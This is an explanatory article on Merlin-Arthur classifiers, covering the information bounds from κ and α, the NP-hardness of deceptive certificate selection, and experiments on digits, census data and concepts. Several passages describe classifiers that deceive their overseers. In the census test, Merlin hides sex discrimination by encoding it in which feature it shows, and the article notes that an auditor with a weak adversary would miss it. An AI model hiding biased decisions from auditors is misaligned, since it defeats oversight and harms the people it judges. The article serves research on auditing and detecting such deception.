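Merlin shows a fish for class A and a fruit for class B, and Arthur classifies accordingly. This strategy fails only for the two images with many items, so both error rates are 1/7. Yet each fish and each fruit appears in exactly one image of each class, so every certificate has a precision of 1/2 and carries no information about the class.

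With 100 kinds of fish and fruit instead of six, both error rates fall below 1%, but the certificates are still useless. The trick works because the fish are spread over many images in class A but concentrated in a single image in class B, which is the only image where Morgana can exploit them.

Asymmetric feature correlation, written κ, measures how far a data set allows this. For a collection F of certificates, a certificate z in F and a class, compute the ratio

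P(X contains z | other class, X contains something in F) / P(X contains z | this class, X contains something in F).

For class A and the six fish, the numerator is 1, because the only image of class B with any fish has all of them. The denominator is 1/6, so the ratio is 6. For each collection F and each class, the largest ratio in each input of the class that contains something in F is averaged over those inputs, and κ is the highest such average. For the fish and fruit, κ is 6.

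### The bound for imperfect programs

The second theorem allows all three programs to make mistakes. Morgana needs to find only the certificates that Merlin uses, about as often as Merlin does. The relative success rate α measures this. For each class, it compares two rates on the inputs that contain a certificate Merlin successfully uses for that class. The first is how often Morgana gets Arthur to return that class when the input belongs to the other class. The second is how often Merlin gets Arthur to return it when the input does belong to that class. α is the first rate divided by the second, and the theorem uses the lower of the two classes' values.

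If B is the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller, then

Pr(M) ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κε_s/α) / (1 − ε_c + κε_s/(αB)).

Suppose the classes are balanced, ε_c is 0.02, ε_s is 0.01 and α is 1. The certificates that Merlin uses successfully for a class then cover at least 98% of that class. At most 1% of the other class can contain any of them, because otherwise Morgana would succeed on more than 1% of it. A data point that contains at least one of these certificates therefore belongs to the class with odds of at least 98 to 1.

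A single certificate can be weaker evidence than the whole collection, but on average by at most a factor of κ. If κ is 10, the odds may be as low as 98 to 10, which gives the wrong class a probability of 10/108, or 9.3%. Subtracting this and the 2% of inputs for which Merlin fails from 1 gives an average precision of at least 0.887. The table shows how the guarantee depends on κ/α with the same error rates.

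| κ/α | Average precision at least | Information at least, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.970 | 0.805 |
| 10 | 0.887 | 0.492 |
| 100 | 0.475 | no guarantee |

Measuring the error rates on a finite test set weakens the bound further. With 10,000 test inputs in each class, we can be 95% confident that the true error rates exceed the measured ones by at most 0.015. The guaranteed information then falls from 0.805 to 0.67 bits for κ/α = 1, and from 0.492 to 0.21 bits for κ/α = 10. This calculation requires values for κ and α, but no knowledge of how the hidden features vary.

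### Can anyone know κ and α?

Nobody can currently calculate κ for a complex data set. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that it is at most the number of possible certificates in one input. For square patches of a fixed size, this limit is roughly the number of pixels. With κ = 784, the number of pixels in a small image of a handwritten digit, matching the first row of the table would require a soundness error of about 1 in 78,000. If any set of pixels can be a certificate, the limit grows exponentially with the number of pixels and is too large to be useful.

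They also conjecture that even a large κ would be hard for a program to exploit. *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection* (Wäldchen, 2023) supports this by proving that it is NP-hard to find the best strategy for a Merlin and Arthur who cooperate to use the least informative certificates possible while keeping both error rates low. The proof uses the problem of choosing k points in a network so that as many links as possible run between them. Each point becomes an input of the wrong class, and each link becomes a choice between a perfectly informative certificate and a useless one that also occurs in the inputs for the link's two end points. The soundness requirement lets Merlin expose only k of these inputs, so using as many useless certificates as possible means finding the k points with the most links between them.

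If a further conjecture about such networks holds, no fast algorithm can guarantee a result within a factor of about m^(1/8) of the most deceptive strategy, where m is the number of certificates. For a million certificates, that factor is only 5.6, so a strategy found quickly could still be quite deceptive. Wäldchen stresses that the result covers only the worst case and doesn't rule out deception. In the fish-and-fruit data, for example, the deceptive strategy is easy to find.

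Deception is also harder in practice because Merlin and Arthur learn their strategy from training data and must then succeed on test data. An intricate set of pixels that happens to have a large κ in the training images may not work on new ones.

The value of α depends on how hard Morgana's search is compared with Merlin's. Wäldchen and colleagues argue that α should be high if Morgana's algorithm is at least as powerful as Merlin's, but they construct an exception. In one class, each image has k non-zero pixels whose values add up to a fixed number, and Merlin shows all of them. For each such image, the other class has an image that contains the same k pixels along with many other non-zero pixels. Merlin shows any k + 1 non-zero pixels for this class. Arthur checks the number of pixels and their sum and is always right, although the certificates for the first class are uninformative. To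 exploit this, Morgana would have to find k pixels with the right sum, which is NP-hard. Merlin's task is easy because images in the first class have no other non-zero pixels.

### Tests on digits and census records

To compare the bound with the true value, Wäldchen and colleagues needed data in which many inputs share the same certificate. They used handwritten digits from MNIST in two pairs, 2 with 4 and 6 with 9. For one image of a 4, they found 13 images that shared the pixels Merlin had picked, and all were 4s. For one image of a 2, they found 16, all of them 2s.

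They assumed that κ and α were constants of moderate size. The bound was then always below the measured average precision. It was close for large masks but fell sharply for very small ones, partly because Arthur tended to classify only one of the two digits well. The bound uses the worse class, so it drops even if the certificates for the other digit are still good. It was also too pessimistic when Merlin was a trained network and Morgana an optimiser, because Merlin had to rely on what it had learned from the training images while Morgana could search each test image directly. These results suggest that κ/α is not large for pairs of digits, but they provide little evidence about photographs.

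Another test, with the digits 1 to 5, measured output encoding with and without Morgana. Without Morgana, Arthur's error rate stayed low even when Merlin could show very few pixels, although the pixels themselves left much of the uncertainty about the digit. Merlin was passing on the missing information through its choice of pixels. With Morgana, the lower bound on this hidden information fell to zero and the error rate rose for small masks, as it should when a few pixels aren't enough to identify the digit.

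In the census experiment, Wäldchen and colleagues tested whether a classifier could discriminate by sex and hide it. They trained Arthur to accept only men, let Merlin show one feature per person, and penalised Merlin for showing the person's sex. They removed marital status and relationship from the data because both strongly indicate sex.

Without a soundness requirement, Merlin hid the discrimination with a code. It showed education for men and weekly working hours for women, so Arthur could still tell them apart by which feature it saw. When soundness had to be at least 90%, Merlin went back to showing sex under the same penalty for doing so, which made the discrimination visible. With a penalty almost three times as large, Merlin hid sex, but the discrimination stopped working and Arthur's accuracy fell to 45%.

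For comparison, they trained ordinary networks to predict sex while keeping the sex feature's importance score low in six common explanation methods, including Integrated Gradients and DeepLift. The networks were about 98% accurate, although the explanations barely highlighted that feature. A network without access to it was only 75% accurate.

The protection was limited when marital status and relationship stayed in the data. Merlin could avoid showing sex and still let Arthur identify it for 71% of people, mostly by showing relationship. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since a value such as "husband" is informative about sex. A person still has to decide whether using that feature counts as discrimination.

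### Earlier games between selectors and classifiers

Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, had already used an adversary to find the words that support each class. Their method has three networks per class. For the class "positive", one selector picks words from positive reviews, another picks words from negative reviews, and a third network is trained to identify which selector picked the words. The selector for negative reviews is trained to make its words look like the other's, so the selector for positive reviews does best by picking words that negative reviews rarely contain. A comma is useless as a code for the class because both kinds of review contain commas.

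The method can also find evidence for both sides of a mixed review. In one beer review, it selected praise for the foam as support for a positive rating and "really light body like water" as support for a negative one. On Amazon book reviews, 69% of the words it selected for the true class matched the reference annotations, compared with 55% for a selector trained without an adversary. On electronics reviews, the figures were 70% and 50%.

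Chang and colleagues proved that the best strategy selects the words with the most information about the class, assuming that words occur independently within each class and that the selector considers each word separately. Real text violates both assumptions. The proof also covers only optimal players, so it gives no bound for trained networks with known error rates. Wäldchen and colleagues replace the independence assumption with κ, and the assumption of optimal play with α and the two error rates.

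Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, studied when such games lead to reliable answers. Their single prover always argues for "yes", whether or not that is correct. In one task, the verifier has to decide whether an image contains a blue plus sign. The prover learns to send the coordinates of the most convincing spot, and the verifier learns to check it. The verifier can see the input as well as the message, whereas Arthur sees only the certificate.

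They found that the equilibria depend on the order of play. If the verifier commits to a strategy before either the input or the prover's strategy is known, every equilibrium is complete and sound. If the prover has to commit first, its best strategy is to send messages that reveal nothing. If both choose at the same time, a complete and sound strategy is an equilibrium, but so is one in which the verifier ignores the prover.

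These results assume that a perfect strategy exists, but for short explanations one often doesn't. For example, four pixels may not be enough to identify every digit, however well the programs play. The bound of Wäldchen and colleagues doesn't require an equilibrium, so one can stop training at any point, measure the error rates and apply the bound.

Small changes to the game can remove the guarantee. In a debate, Arthur sees Merlin's and Morgana's features side by side. Wäldchen and colleagues construct data in which each feature alone carries zero information, but Arthur is always right because the two features together identify the input. When Arthur has to judge each feature alone, the best strategy on the same data has error rates of 1/3. Another version replaces Morgana with a second classifier that receives the features Merlin left out. Merlin and Arthur can then use the word "The"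 as a code for "the opposite of what this review seems to say", and the leftover words don't help the second classifier.

### More classes, and concepts instead of pixels

The theorems cover two classes, and the experiments with pixels used small images. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to photographs and up to 1,000 classes. A separate model first turns each image into scores for concepts, and Merlin and Morgana then select concepts instead of pixels. For photographs, the scores came from the text-and-image model CLIP, and each certificate contained 32 concepts. The table compares this version with one based on pixels and with ResNet-50, an ordinary image classifier. COCOLogic is a set of photographs classified by logical rules about the objects in them. All figures are percentages.

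| Data | Pixels: completeness | Pixels: soundness | Concepts: completeness | Concepts: soundness | ResNet-50 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 15.3 | 96.3 | 83.3 | 99.99 | 81.5 |
| ImageNet | 35.1 | 99.7 | 67.0 | 99.9 | 76.0 |
| COCOLogic | 42.6 | 97.7 | 75.4 | 97.9 | 65.8 |

The pixel version shows that high soundness alone means little, since Arthur can achieve it by often returning "don't know". Concepts have an advantage partly because each concept score summarises the whole image, whereas in the pixel version Arthur could receive only 32 of a CIFAR-100 image's 1,024 pixels.

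For more than two classes, Turan and colleagues apply the theorem to one class at a time, such as "coffee mug or not". This gives no useful guarantee for most ImageNet classes. If one image in 1,000 is a coffee mug, always answering "not a mug" is right 99.9% of the time, and the entropy of the correct answer is 0.011 bits. The precision must be above 0.999 for the bound to guarantee any information. With a completeness of 67%, the guaranteed precision for an average class is at most 0.67.

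Turan and colleagues don't calculate the bound. They describe the theory as a motivation rather than a measurement, and point out that κ and α cannot in general be estimated from data. They suggest that κ is at most the number of concepts active in an image, but this holds only if each certificate is a single concept. When Merlin shows 32 concepts together, every combination of 32 counts as a possible certificate.

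Precise scores bring back the problem of values that no two inputs share. Two photographs practically never have the same 32 CLIP scores, so almost any certificate has perfect precision. Rounding the scores to "present" or "absent" would help but lose some accuracy.

### Informative about the data, not necessarily about the cause

Morgana can expose a misleading feature only if the test data contain inputs that reveal it. If Arthur accepts water as evidence of a ship, Morgana can fool him by showing him the water in a photograph of an empty sea. But if every photograph of water in the data also contains a ship, she has no such photograph to use. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that each certificate is probably either informative in the real world or misrepresented in the data. A strange certificate can therefore show where the data are biased, but only if a person notices it.

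Turan and colleagues tested this with computer-generated scenes in which an irrelevant attribute, such as the colour grey, was correlated with a class during training but not in the final test. Their classifier, trained only on scenes with this shortcut, scored 99.4% on similar scenes and 94.2% on the final test, so the adversary had not prevented it from using the shortcut. Adding 5% of scenes without the shortcut to the training data raised the final score to 98.9%. The score of a similar network without an adversary rose from 95.0% to 96.1%. The adversary helped the classifier learn more from the few counterexamples, but the classifier still needed them.

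The method also produces a new classifier, Arthur, and explains Arthur's decisions. A bank could train Arthur on the decisions of its existing classifier, and the bound would then apply to the information that the features in the certificates carry about those decisions. The bound would not show that the existing classifier uses these features, since a copy of a feature can be just as informative as the original.

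Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that regulators require companies to use Merlin-Arthur classifiers for decisions such as hiring. An auditor would take the company's past decisions as the correct labels, which makes completeness perfect, and measure soundness with their own Morgana. If soundness is high, the auditor can examine Merlin's certificates for features such as race or sex. The auditor's Morgana must be about as powerful as the company's Merlin, because measured soundness would also be high with a weak Morgana.
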